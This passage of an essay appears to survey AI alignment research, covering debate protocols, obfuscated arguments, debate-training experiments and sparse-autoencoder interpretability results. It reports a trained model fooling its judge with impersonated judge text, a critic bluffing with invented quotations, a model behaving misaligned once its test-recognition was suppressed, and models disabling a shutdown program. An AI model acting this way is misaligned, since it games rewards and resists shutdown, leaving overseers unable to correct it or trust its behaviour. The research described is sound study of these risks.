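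Irving and colleagues support the idea with a theorem from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them. They replace the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, so its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, this judge can solve problems in the class P. If one agent proposes answers for it to check, it can solve problems in NP. If two agents play perfectly in a debate of polynomial length, it can solve problems in PSPACE, which contains every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, though nobody has proved it.

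One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice says how many primes there are below some 100-digit number, which is far too many to count one by one. She also says how many are in the lower half of the range and how many are in the upper half, and the judge checks that these add up to her total. If her total is wrong, at least one of the two counts must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, and they continue. After a little over 330 rounds only one number is left, and the judge tests whether it is prime, which a computer can do quickly. If Alice gave the right total at the start, Bob can't win. The judge only has to do some addition and test one number.

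The theorem refutes the claim that supervisors can never get correct answers to questions they couldn't answer or check themselves. But it assumes that both agents play perfectly, however much computation this takes, and that the judge never makes a mistake. Such generous assumptions weaken a proof that a method can work, because the method may work only when they hold, though they would strengthen a proof that it can't work. Irving and colleagues call their complexity results analogies, and say that whether debate works with people is an empirical question.

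They also built a toy system. Two programs saw an image of a handwritten digit, but the judge, a small neural network, did not. One program argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels to the judge. The judge recognised 59.4% of digits from six random pixels. When the programs chose the six pixels, it picked the honest program for 88.9% of images, even though an image counted only if the honest program beat all nine wrong digits. With four pixels, the corresponding figures were 48.2% and 85.2%.

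The honest program's success depended heavily on the liar having to commit to a particular false digit in advance. When the liar could change its answer during the game, the honest program won only 74.4% of the six-pixel games. So honesty can have an advantage in a real program, at least under the right rules. However, the programs couldn't lie about the colour of a pixel, whereas debaters facing a human judge can invent facts. The programs also knew more than the judge but weren't better at reasoning.

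### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In the prime-counting example, Bob always knows which half contains the mistake, but an agent with limited computing power might not. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), found that this is a serious problem when people debate physics questions. They had already changed the rules to stop dishonest debaters from using several other tricks. For example, to deal with ambiguous statements, they let a debater question a saved copy of the opponent that didn't know how the debate had continued. But they had no solution for this problem, which they called obfuscated arguments.

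Suppose a dishonest debater defends a false conclusion with a 1,000-step argument that works only if every step is right. Exactly one step is wrong, and neither debater knows which. The honest debater knows the conclusion is false, perhaps because a different method gives another answer, but can only say that each step has a 0.1% chance of being the wrong one.

If the honest debater could tell which half of the steps contained the flaw, they could narrow it down to one step in ten rounds, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. If they have to guess each round, they will reach the flaw in about one debate in a thousand. A judge who checked 100 steps at random would find the flaw only 10% of the time.

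The judge can't just reject arguments like this, because a correct argument may also have 1,000 steps. A dishonest opponent can say that it contains a mistake but that they don't know where. Suppose the judge initially thinks the argument is equally likely to be sound or to have one flaw. After checking 100 of the 1,000 steps and finding no flaw, the judge should still think there is a 47% chance that it has one.

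Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with a very large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, but nobody knows a quick way to find its factors. The dishonest debater picks a threshold X and claims that the number has no prime factors below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but would have to do part of the work of factoring the number to say which. Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular case would make debate fail, because the honest debater might be able to explain why mistakes are so much harder to find in one argument than in the other.

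Barnes and Christiano are more worried by a general method for making such arguments. The dishonest debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if their answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. They argue that the subclaim is true and supports their answer, then defend the subclaim in the same way. After many repetitions, they either reach a true claim they can safely defend or accumulate enough false assumptions to prove almost anything. Barnes and Christiano believed they could construct arguments like this for every physics question they had studied.

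They concluded that they had been too optimistic about debate. The 2018 theorem is still correct, but it relied on unlimited computing power to find the flaw. They still expected debate to work for arguments that are short enough to check or that would still hold despite a few mistakes, but they doubted that such arguments could justify many of the important decisions people will want AI to make.

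A later proposal, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), proves that the side arguing for the correct answer can expect to outscore the other even if its computing power is limited. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that people could judge. This avoids the problem by giving up much of the appeal of debate, which was that debaters could go straight to the point in dispute.

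### How prover-estimator debate responds

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, let the debaters skip most of the argument again by changing the second debater's task. Alice, the prover, makes an argument. Bob, the estimator, only has to give reasonable probabilities rather than find the flaw in the argument, and Alice tries to show that the probabilities are wrong.

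1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question. Bob estimates the probability that the true answer is yes, and Alice receives a small reward that is larger, on average, the more closely his estimate agrees with her answer.
2. Alice bets on whether Bob's estimate for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims. Together, these imply a new probability for the claim they are meant to support.
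4. If the new probability differs from Bob's earlier estimate in the direction that Alice bet on, she wins an amount proportional to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, she loses that amount.
5. Alice chooses one subclaim, and they repeat the process for it with higher stakes.
6. In the last round, a person judges a claim that is small enough to check directly, and the score depends on how far Bob's estimate was from the person's answer.

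Suppose Alice tries the flawed 1,000-step argument. Bob gives a low probability to her conclusion, so she gets almost nothing at the start. When she splits the argument in half, he says each half has a 50% chance of containing the flaw. After about ten splits, he gives the remaining step a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either, so she can't win on average by betting against his estimates. Not knowing the flaw's location did her no harm in the original debate, but here it stops her from winning.

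The new rules could also let a dishonest Bob reject a good argument. If all 1,000 steps are correct, he can claim that exactly one is wrong and give each a 0.1% chance of being the wrong one. Together, these estimates imply that the conclusion is certainly unproven, but each is off by only 0.1 percentage points, and that is the largest error Alice can show at any one step.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee a win for an honest Alice only if her argument is stable. Suppose each subclaim's answer has a probability of at most ε of being changed from the truth. The argument is ρ-stable if these changes alter the conclusion with probability at most ρ × ε, however they are correlated. For example, if two thirds of the studies of a drug found that it works, removing the majority would require overturning a quarter of those positive studies. The claim that most studies support the drug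 is therefore 4-stable, even if there are thousands of studies. But if a conclusion needs all 1,000 of its supporting claims to be true, ρ is 1,000.

The theorem has two parts. If Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and has a stable way to split the question, her average score is at least

1/ρ^(d+1),

where d is the number of times she splits a claim, whatever Bob does. And whatever strategy Alice uses, some Bob with only moderately more computing power can hold her average score to about this amount multiplied by the fraction of questions she answers correctly. She therefore does best by answering correctly. The second part doesn't require stability, so the protocol may reject a true claim with a fragile argument, but an adequate Bob will not let Alice profit on average from false ones.

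The guarantee is of little practical use for an argument that depends on every step. If Alice splits 1,000 steps in half ten times and both halves must always be right, ρ is 2 and her guaranteed score is 1/2,048. This is about as weak a training signal as checking single steps at random. Splitting the argument into more pieces at once would take fewer rounds, but the bound on Bob's computation contains a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of pieces. This factor is 64 for two pieces and more than a billion for ten.

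Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a suitable Bob exists, but not that training would find him. The procedure they use to construct his strategy needs the true answers, so nobody could run it on the hard questions that debate is for. They also assume that people judge the final small claims correctly, an assumption that systematic human errors would violate. The main theorem in an early preprint was wrong because of how the preprint defined stability, and the July 2026 version corrects this.

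They also don't know whether stability is necessary, or how many important questions have stable arguments. They suggest that science and law often combine many uncertain pieces of evidence, while mathematical proofs usually need every step. Debaters might therefore have to give computer-checked proofs for the mathematical parts. The theorem does refute the claim that obfuscation must defeat every form of recursive debate between agents with limited computing power. But many of the honest arguments that worried Barnes and Christiano in 2020 were long and fragile, and the new protocol would still reject these.

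### Experiments with people and AI models

The largest recent experiment with human judges gives modest support to debate. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people online and asked them about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. About half started with a false general belief about their topic, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed. Participants chose between two statements, read what AI models wrote about them, and chose again.

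In the debate condition, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the two statements over three rounds. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant increase. In the comparison condition, consultancy, a single copy argued for one of the statements, which was false half the time, while the participant asked it questions. Accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The improvement is less impressive than it sounds. Guessing gives 50% accuracy, so people who merely lost confidence in a false belief and guessed would account for more than half of the rise. Judging from the percentages, there were only about 90 judges in the debate condition and 80 in the other, so the nine-point difference in final accuracy could easily be due to chance. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by their confidence, did better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

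Carro and colleagues found less benefit when AI models were the judges. GPT-5.2's score rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop was not quite statistically significant. The score of a small model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Debate can evidently help some judges and harm others, even with the same debaters.

The choice of baseline also affects how good debate looks. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that in experiments from 2023 and 2024, judges did better with debate than with consultancy when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. A consultant required to mislead the judge is a weak baseline. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) avoids this problem by not forcing anyone to argue for a false answer. It found that untrained debaters help only if the critic is better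 than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, according to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026).

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate for its original purpose, training. They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve competition-style mathematics problems. The only reward came from a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which judged whether each answer was correct. In the baseline, the judge saw only the solution. In the debate version, the AI being trained also played a critic who argued that the solution was wrong, and the critic earned whatever reward the solver did not. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

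Without a critic, the AI learned to fool the judge, and its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions included text written as if it came from the judge or the critic. With a critic, the judge stayed accurate for much longer and the AI's performance didn't collapse. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the baseline and 77.3% for an AI trained on the correct answers. The stability matters more than the two-point gain, because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

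This refutes the claim that a strong model will always quickly learn to exploit a fixed, weaker judge, at least for this kind of task. It also shows that debate training is practical for a capable model, though slower than the baseline. But Kenton and colleagues had to limit the critic to 150 words. In early trials without a limit, it wrote at great length and won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards long answers. They think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them. They also describe a concurrent study by other researchers in which the solver's accuracy improved while the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

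Another of their tests is relevant to the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. They rewarded a critic for persuading the judge of the correct verdict, whatever it was. The critic improved slowly, although the same model could learn to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. That was apparently easier than persuading a judge whose verdicts were noisy and hard to change.

None of these experiments tests prover-estimator debate. They use short exchanges in which the judge reads everything, so they are also unlikely to show whether long obfuscated arguments would succeed. A better test would use questions whose answers the researchers know and have skilled debaters construct arguments with flaws they can't locate themselves. The researchers would then check whether judges reach the right answer nearly every time, because a protocol can beat its baseline by a statistically significant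 margin and still be much too unreliable for supervising a dangerous system.

### Human learning and evolution

Some arguments about alignment use examples from nature. Yudkowsky says in *AGI Ruin* that nobody knows how to use rewards and sensory data to make an AI care about particular things in the world rather than its own inputs. Some researchers reply that human development does this routinely. People's brains learn partly from crude reward signals, such as pleasure and pain, yet most people come to care about their families and not just about the sight of them. Their values also survive big changes in how they understand the world. For example, children still like animals after learning that animals are made of cells.

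Yudkowsky and Soares instead compare training with evolution, which selected for leaving descendants but produced people who invented birth control. If AI training works the same way, selecting an AI for good behaviour could produce one with different goals.

These examples are compatible. Evolution's failure refutes the claim that optimising hard for a goal always produces a mind with that goal, and human learning refutes the claim that no learning process can produce a mind that cares about things outside itself. Even together, they don't show what AI training will do, so people argue about which process it resembles more.

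The researchers who prefer human learning argue that evolution shaped people's values only indirectly. It shaped the brain's learning rules and reward system, and each person's values developed from these and from experience. In AI, developers choose the learning rules and rewards, and training acts directly on the network that ends up with the values. The researchers also argue that evolution failed to make people value genetic fitness because a reward can only strengthen thoughts that someone has, and people's ancestors never thought about genetic fitness. On this view, the same problem needn't arise in AI, because a language model has read a great deal about what people want before its developers start to reward it for helping them.

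Those who prefer the evolutionary comparison can answer that the right comparison depends on where the AI does most of its learning. If most of its abilities come from its own thinking and learning, as Soares expects in a sharp left turn, the developers are in a position like evolution's, and the AI's own learning is like a human lifetime. If training still supplies most of them, training is better compared to a human lifetime. People who disagree about where most of the learning happens will draw opposite conclusions from the same biological facts.

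Even if the human comparison is the right one, it shows only that a learning process can reliably produce minds that care about certain kinds of things. Developers also need to be able to choose what those things are. Parents have some influence over what their children value, but they don't design their children's reward system, and they often fail to pass on their religion or politics. Nobody has observed how a person's values would change if they became vastly more intelligent than everyone else. Human learning is therefore a working example for a criterion like "cares about other people in ordinary circumstances", but alignment requires something more specific in much less ordinary circumstances.

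### Whether success carries over to stronger systems

The most serious objection to possibility proofs from present-day models is that a method may work only because the AI is still weak. A human judge might follow a debate between today's models but be helpless against debaters who can predict exactly which false arguments the judge will believe. A more capable AI might also recognise that it is in training and behave well until it has a chance to do something else. In both cases, earlier successes would be real but misleading. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the gap between people and a superhuman AI may cause different kinds of failure from the gap between their two Gemini models, which had similar designs and training.

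There is a little evidence about how oversight changes as the skill gap between the overseer and the AI widens. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* describes a 2025 study that compared four games between an overseer and a stronger AI, including debate and a search for hidden flaws in code. At a fixed difference in skill, the overseer was most likely to succeed in debate, but the success rate fell in all four games as the overseen system became stronger. This suggests that debate can eventually fail even if it works better than the alternatives.

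Kenton and colleagues widened the gap by weakening the judge. They stopped it from reasoning before it answered and limited its answers to fewer than fifty words. The critic began to invent quotations and bluff, and the judge often believed it. Letting the solver reply to the critic raised the solver's accuracy almost to the level it had reached with the normal judge and no reply. So more rounds of debate may compensate for some of the gap, although nobody knows how far this can continue.

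A more informative experiment would keep the judges the same and train a series of increasingly capable debaters to win. The questions should have known answers that the judges couldn't find on their own, and some debaters should have strong incentives to deceive. Researchers would measure the judges' accuracy with each generation of debaters and predict the next result before testing it. If accuracy declined steadily, they could estimate how large a gap in capability between debaters and judges the protocol can handle. If accuracy stayed high over several generations, this would count against a critic who expected a gradual decline.

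It would do much less to persuade a critic who expects a sudden change at an untested level of ability. The critic could help by naming the cause of the change, so that researchers could try to reproduce that cause in a weaker system. For example, if the cause is learning outside training, they could let the debaters keep notes and improve their own methods for weeks, while the judge gets no extra help. If debate kept working, the critic would have to explain why this kind of learning was harmless here but would be disastrous in a more capable AI. If debate stopped working, defenders could no longer rely on results from debaters that didn't learn this way.

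## What failed attempts and disappointing results show

Repeated failures make it more likely both that an approach won't work and that it can't. They are strong evidence against the approach if a workable one would normally have succeeded by now, but each failure is only weak evidence if even a workable approach would usually fail.

### How much ten failures should change someone's mind

Suppose someone starts out 30% confident that an approach is a non-starter. If it is feasible, each attempt has a 10% chance of success, whatever happened in the others. If it is a non-starter, every attempt fails. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, then gives the probability of a non-starter after n failures as

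0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.9ⁿ).

If an approach initially has a 30% chance of being infeasible, and each attempt at a feasible approach has an independent 10% chance of success, then ten failures in a row raise the probability of infeasibility only to about 55%. This is because a feasible approach would also fail ten times in a row about 35% of the time. It takes 36 failures to reach 95%. If each attempt at a feasible approach had a 50% chance of success, six failures would be enough.

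| Chance of success per attempt, if feasible | Probability of a non-starter after ten failures | Failures needed to reach 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 32% | 378 |
| 10% | 55% | 36 |
| 50% | 99.8% | 6 |

Two people can therefore agree on how many attempts failed and still disagree about whether the approach can work, because one of them thinks that if it could work, success would have been easy.

Usually nobody knows the success rate, and failures are evidence about that too. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the approach cannot work, a 35% chance that each attempt succeeds half the time, and a 35% chance that each attempt succeeds only 1% of the time. Ten failures almost rule out the 50% success rate. They raise the probability that the approach cannot work from 30% to about 49%, and they lower the chance that the next attempt will succeed from about 18% to 0.5%.

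Ten failures are then a strong reason to expect an eleventh, but they still don't make it more likely than not that the approach can't work. In the earlier notation, they lower the product of f and g much more than they lower f. Failures provide little evidence for distinguishing an approach with no working version from one whose working version is very hard to find. In this example, it would take over 300 failures to become 95% confident that the approach can't work.

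### Failures that count for less

The calculation is valid only if the attempts are independent, and attempts by ten teams that rely on the same faulty component are not. If we keep the 10% success rate but add a 50% chance that all the attempts share a flaw that would make them fail even if the approach is feasible, ten failures raise the probability of a non-starter to only 39%. No number of further failures of the same kind could raise it above 46%. To learn more, someone has to make an attempt without the suspected flaw.

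Failure is also weaker evidence against an approach when little effort went into the attempt. If a student spends a month on an idea that would take a good team three years, the attempt might have a 1% chance of success even if the idea is sound. A critic who counts it as a full failure gives it too much weight. A failure by skilled people who badly wanted the approach to succeed deserves more weight.

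Defenders can also change the approach after each failure. This is often reasonable, since most inventions need several tries. But if they can always say that the last attempt wasn't the real approach, no failure will count as evidence against it.

Around 1970, the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos proposed a way to judge such changes. He thought scientists work in research programmes, each with a hard core of ideas that its supporters refuse to give up and a protective belt of other assumptions that they adjust when predictions fail. He called a programme progressive if the adjustments lead to new predictions and some come true, and degenerating if they only explain away known failures.

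Nineteenth-century astronomers twice defended Newton's theory of gravity by proposing an unseen planet. When Uranus didn't follow the orbit the theory predicted, they worked out where a planet pulling on it should be, and found Neptune. Mercury's orbit also differed slightly from the prediction, so they proposed another planet, which they named Vulcan. Nobody found it, and Einstein's theory of gravity later explained the orbit without it. Both proposals were reasonable, but only the first led to a new prediction that came true.

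Lakatos thought it could be rational to continue with a degenerating programme, since it might recover, as long as people were honest about its record. His friend Paul Feyerabend objected that a standard with no time limit never requires anyone to stop. That is a fair objection to using the standard as a rule for quitting, but the standard is still useful for weighing evidence. An approach modified only to accommodate its last failure has not yet passed any test, because it has made no risky new prediction.

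### Sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind

One of the best-documented disappointments in alignment research concerns sparse autoencoders (SAEs), a tool for splitting a network's activity into features that people can interpret. When a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Single neurons are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things. An SAE is a second network that represents the activations using a large set of possible features, or latents, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers train it to rebuild the original activations from those few latents as accurately as possible, and hope that each latent will match one concept.

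Google DeepMind's interpretability team invested heavily in this idea. In an early progress update, the team named scaling SAEs to larger models and doing more basic science on them as its two main goals. But it was hard to tell how well SAEs worked, because nobody has a list of the true concepts in a language model to compare the latents with. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on the team reported testing SAEs on a practical task to find out. They reasoned that SAEs should already make something new possible if they were going to help with ambitious goals later.

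The task was to detect when a user wants something harmful. They studied a 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 and trained the detectors on 4,046 prompts. Some of the harmful prompts included jailbreaks, attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safety training. Some of the harmless ones looked harmful, for example because the user quoted a dangerous request and asked how many words it contained. The hardest test used 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks and disguises that were not in the training data.

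The baseline was a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. Smith and colleagues scored each detector by how reliably it ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones, with 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training prompts and over 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones.

SAE detectors did worse. A detector that used a single latent couldn't fit the training prompts. One with about 20 latents could, and it did well on new prompts of the same kind, but it fell behind the linear probe on unfamiliar ones, usually by a small margin. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap between SAE detectors and the linear probe. Smith and colleagues also gave a linear probe the SAE's reconstructions of the activations instead of the originals. Its score on the unfamiliar prompts fell by 0.048 with the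 original SAEs and 0.039 with the retrained ones, which suggests that the SAEs were discarding relevant information.

They had expected the opposite, that SAEs would have an advantage on unfamiliar prompts, because a detector that depends on a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to rely on accidental features of its training data.

SAEs did help in one way. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks, which led the researchers to notice that only their harmless prompts contained questions. They removed this and other accidental differences before the main tests, so the linear probe benefited from the SAEs too. However, other researchers used simpler methods to find such problems.

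Kantamneni, Engels and their colleagues (2025) tested sparse autoencoder (SAE) detectors when data was scarce, labels were wrong, or test data differed from training data. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that SAEs sometimes beat other methods on individual datasets, but adding them to a collection of those methods gave no consistent improvement. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers say they repeatedly found promising results for SAEs that disappeared once they tried hard to find a strong alternative. They had wanted SAEs to succeed, so the failures are unlikely to be due to a lack of enthusiasm.

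### What the team concluded

Smith and colleagues said their own results were disheartening but alone would not have changed the team's direction. They also cited other negative results on making models forget information, steering their behaviour and detecting deception. They thought most of the successes with a clear comparison to other methods were niche or contrived, such as identifying text that follows a simple programming pattern. They decided to deprioritise basic research on SAEs and suspected the field had invested too much in them.

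Their main argument has the same form as the calculation above. They couldn't conclude much from any one failure, because nobody yet knew which tasks suited SAEs. But they argued that if SAEs were a big step forward for interpretability, it should have been easier to find important tasks where SAEs beat the alternatives. This assumes that a revolutionary tool would have had a high chance of success on each task. If that chance were 50%, five independent failures would raise an initial 30% doubt to 93%.

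The failures weren't fully independent, though. Several came from tests of detectors, and all involved SAEs from the same few years, so they could share a flaw that later SAEs might avoid. The failures also increase doubt that existing SAEs are revolutionary, which is different from doubting that any SAE could be useful.

Smith and colleagues doubted that SAEs would meet an ambitious criterion, but they didn't claim that no version could. They wrote that SAEs were "not likely to be a gamechanger any time soon and plausibly never will be". They also denied that SAEs were useless or that everyone should stop working on them, and said they might return to the research if someone made progress on the main problems.

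They also explained that they couldn't say more because it was extremely hard to tell fundamental problems from fixable ones. Even a perfect SAE might fail their test if "harmful intent" isn't a simple combination of a few concepts inside the model, which might be a fundamental problem for SAEs. Or the model might have suitable concepts that existing SAEs miss or represent badly, in which case better training might help. SAEs might also represent accidental features of the data just as well as the important ones, so that choosing a few latents doesn't favour the right ones. The researchers guessed that several of these explanations were partly true.

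Some problems do seem fixable, such as feature absorption, in which a general latent stops responding to cases that a more specific latent covers. For example, a latent for words beginning with S might not respond to "short" because another latent already represents that word. Smith and colleagues thought Matryoshka SAEs, a fairly small change to the training method, had made substantial progress on this problem.

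The interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that the harmful-intent test wasn't a good test of SAEs. He thought detectors restricted to a few latents might not do much better than ordinary linear probes even if an SAE divided the activations perfectly into human concepts. If so, failure was likely whether or not SAEs worked as intended, so it is only weak evidence against them. He thought a fairer test would have people inspect the latents and decide which ones a detector may use, because this would make use of people's ability to understand them.

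A member of the DeepMind team replied that people care about detecting harmful intent, so it counts against SAEs if linear probes can do this and SAEs can't. Marks and the team were using different criteria. The result is weak evidence about whether SAEs find a model's real concepts, but stronger evidence about whether to use them to detect harmful prompts.

Marks also thought that some of the failures should lower people's opinion of interpretability in general. If a method that requires no understanding of the model works, that is a reason to doubt that the task needed interpretability. Potts gives reasons to limit this conclusion in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. For example, researchers who studied a circuit called an induction head, which helps models continue repeated patterns, used what they learned to design better models of another type. That success doesn't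 make SAEs any better, but a critic of interpretability as a whole has to account for it.

### Where the features helped

The best evidence for SAEs comes from cases where researchers didn't know in advance what they were looking for. In one auditing exercise, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and others who didn't know the goal tried to discover it. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, says SAEs are useful for tasks such as extracting a hidden goal.

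The exercise was easier than a real audit would be. A small fraction of the documents in the investigators' dataset were obviously suspicious, so some of the solutions amounted to a sophisticated search for those documents. Marks, who helped run the exercise, later acknowledged that ordinary semantic search, which finds text by its meaning, was a good alternative. The exercise shows that SAEs can help investigators find a hidden goal, but not that the investigators needed them.

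Researchers studying hallucinations, a model's false statements, made a more surprising discovery. They found some latents that were active only for names of people and things the model knew facts about, and others that were active only for names it knew nothing about. Changing the activity of these latents made the model invent facts instead of saying it didn't know, or say it didn't know the answer to an easy question. The researchers hadn't been looking for latents that control whether a model refuses to answer. In Lakatos's terms, this counts in favour of SAEs, because the latents led to a new prediction about the model's behaviour, which the researchers then confirmed.

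An audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 Anthropic model, was less encouraging. The model seemed to behave perfectly in Anthropic's existing alignment tests, partly because it had become good at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction in its activations associated with recognising a test, it showed misaligned behaviour about 8% of the time. The direction might also have contained something related to misalignment itself, which would make the 8% misleading, but Google DeepMind doubts that it did.

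SAEs didn't beat the best method in that audit, which found the direction by comparing the activations for just two contrasting prompts. The DeepMind team says that in 2024 it would certainly have predicted that SAEs would make this kind of steering easier. With the harmful-intent result, that makes two failed predictions about tasks where the researchers already knew which concept they wanted. Both failures fit the team's later view that SAEs are good for unplanned discovery, but someone who knows what to study should build a dataset for it.

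This modest view could be a way of redefining success after a failure, since some people had originally hoped that SAEs would find concepts nobody had thought of, represent them cleanly, and give a complete account of what a model was thinking. Only the first hope has held up fairly well. But Marks said he had always treated SAEs as a rough way of grouping a model's activations, and had never thought that complete and precise interpretability would be much more valuable than the vague kind. He isn't redefining success, because he held the modest criterion before the failures. People who had expected a complete account should change their minds much more, and Marks agrees.

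### The case for pragmatic interpretability

The DeepMind team drew a broader lesson about how to choose research projects. Its leader, Neel Nanda, had once hoped to reverse-engineer AI models completely. Wiblin, who interviewed him in July 2025, described a more modest aim of picking up 90% of the concepts a model uses 90% of the time and relying on other techniques to fill the gaps. That December, Nanda (2025) argued in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* for choosing projects by their connection to concrete safety goals.

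In the team's written case for this approach, researchers pick a goal that would help make advanced AI safe, then choose a proxy task they can measure on today's models. For example, if they want to stop future models from behaving differently in tests, they can try to suppress that behaviour in a current model. They start with the simplest methods, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning, and develop more complicated ones only if these fail. If they are just exploring, they set a time limit (often two weeks) and then look for an objective test of what they found.

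The team thinks this would have saved it time on SAEs. In 2024 it mostly measured how accurately SAEs could reconstruct activations with few latents. It improved those scores but didn't know what a smaller error implied about what SAEs could do. It now thinks it learned little about SAEs' central promise in the first six months after the Anthropic paper that got it interested. Reconstruction accuracy was a poor test because it would probably have improved whether or not SAEs were going to be useful.

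An investigation of Gemini 2.5 Pro shows that simple methods can explain behavior that looks like self-preservation. The model had to solve math problems on a computer and was warned that it would be shut down before it finished. It sometimes disabled the program that would shut it down. The researchers read its reasoning and found that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they told it clearly that the shutdown came first, it always complied. Another group later found that some OpenAI models occasionally resisted even after this clarification, so the explanation may not apply to every model.

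The team said that complete reverse-engineering still seemed far out of reach, but that they couldn't rule out success with more time and investment. They thought the next researcher who joined the field should work on measurable tasks, while ambitious reverse-engineering continued as one of several approaches.

### Objections to the pragmatic approach

A few days later, Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI writing in a personal capacity, defended the ambitious goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He argues that people who don't know why a safety method works can't tell when it will stop working. He compares understanding a model's mechanisms to using a proper debugger, which can reveal many mistaken assumptions at once, whereas someone who only prints messages from a program learns a little from each experiment.

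He also argues that progress on ambitious work can be measured. A researcher can replace part of a network with an explanation of what it does and check whether the network still performs well. Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest such tests, so there is plenty of room to improve. In 2022, the best explanation of one simple behaviour involved over two dozen attention heads, components that move information between words, each with 64 channels. Gao and his colleagues can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. However, they did this by training new models to be easier to understand, and it is not yet clear that they could do the same for an existing model.

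Gao admits that full understanding might not be possible. One commenter called it unattainable, because AIs absorb much of the world's detail and no person can hold all of it in their head. Gao might reply that a person only needs to be able to answer any particular question, given enough time, but the commenter argued that the person would still have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates their answer. This is a claim that the approach cannot work, because the reason applies to every version of it. But the commenter agreed that people might settle for good approximate arguments, and then wondered what made the goal more ambitious than the pragmatic one. They also liked most of the ambitious research and wanted it to continue. Someone can think a goal is impossible and still support work towards it, because the work may produce something else of value.

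Other critics worry about what the emphasis on measurable tasks will exclude. One commenter on the DeepMind post argued that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's discoveries, and that asking for a practical use within ten years would steer people away from such work. The team had partly conceded this, saying that it wanted some researchers to follow their curiosity but thought too many already did. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* adds that if researchers judge interpretability by whether it beats methods that need fewer resources, work will survive by winning that comparison, whether or not it produces understanding.

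The objection most relevant to SAEs is that a comparison on today's models may favour the wrong method. Researchers can sometimes get a model to reveal a secret by writing the beginning of its answer. One commenter expected this to work less well on future models that are more coherent and more alert to the trick. A member of the DeepMind team also thought that simply questioning models, or reading what they write, may not always be enough. If so, SAEs could lose to simple methods now and still be valuable later. But this argument is hard to distinguish from a defence of a degenerating programme unless its proponents can name a situation in which the simple methods should fail and SAEs should succeed. The commenter suggested creating one by training a model to recognise the trick, so that researchers could test the prediction before more capable models arrive.

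### Sparse autoencoders in late 2026

Researchers are still looking for alternatives. *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026) notes that not all SAE latents correspond to features that people can understand and act on. It considers rethinking what the basic units of a model's computation are, or letting people question and edit models in ordinary language. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* tries to combine the two camps' aims. It credits the pragmatic camp with grounding research in real behaviour, but says both camps are missing something. Newer methods use one model to describe another's activations in plain English, but the describing model can report thoughts that the other never had.

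SAEs now look like one tool among several for exploring a model or dataset when nobody knows what to look for. Even there, it is unclear how often they beat methods that need fewer resources. There are fairly strong reasons to be pessimistic about the original hope for SAEs, because they repeatedly failed at tasks where their supporters expected them to do well, and larger SAEs keep finding concepts that smaller ones missed. The evidence that SAEs cannot work is much weaker, because the failures all involved particular SAEs and nobody has identified a flaw that every future version must share. Better SAEs alone would still not meet Soares's conditions for interpretability, which also require an AI that people can aim.

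## Deciding how much effort a doubtful approach deserves

How much work an approach deserves depends on more than its chance of success, and philosophers of science have treated the two questions separately since the 1970s. For example, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority without saying that they cannot work, and Yudkowsky recommended generous funding for an amplification scheme that he expected to fail.

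### Believing a theory and working on it

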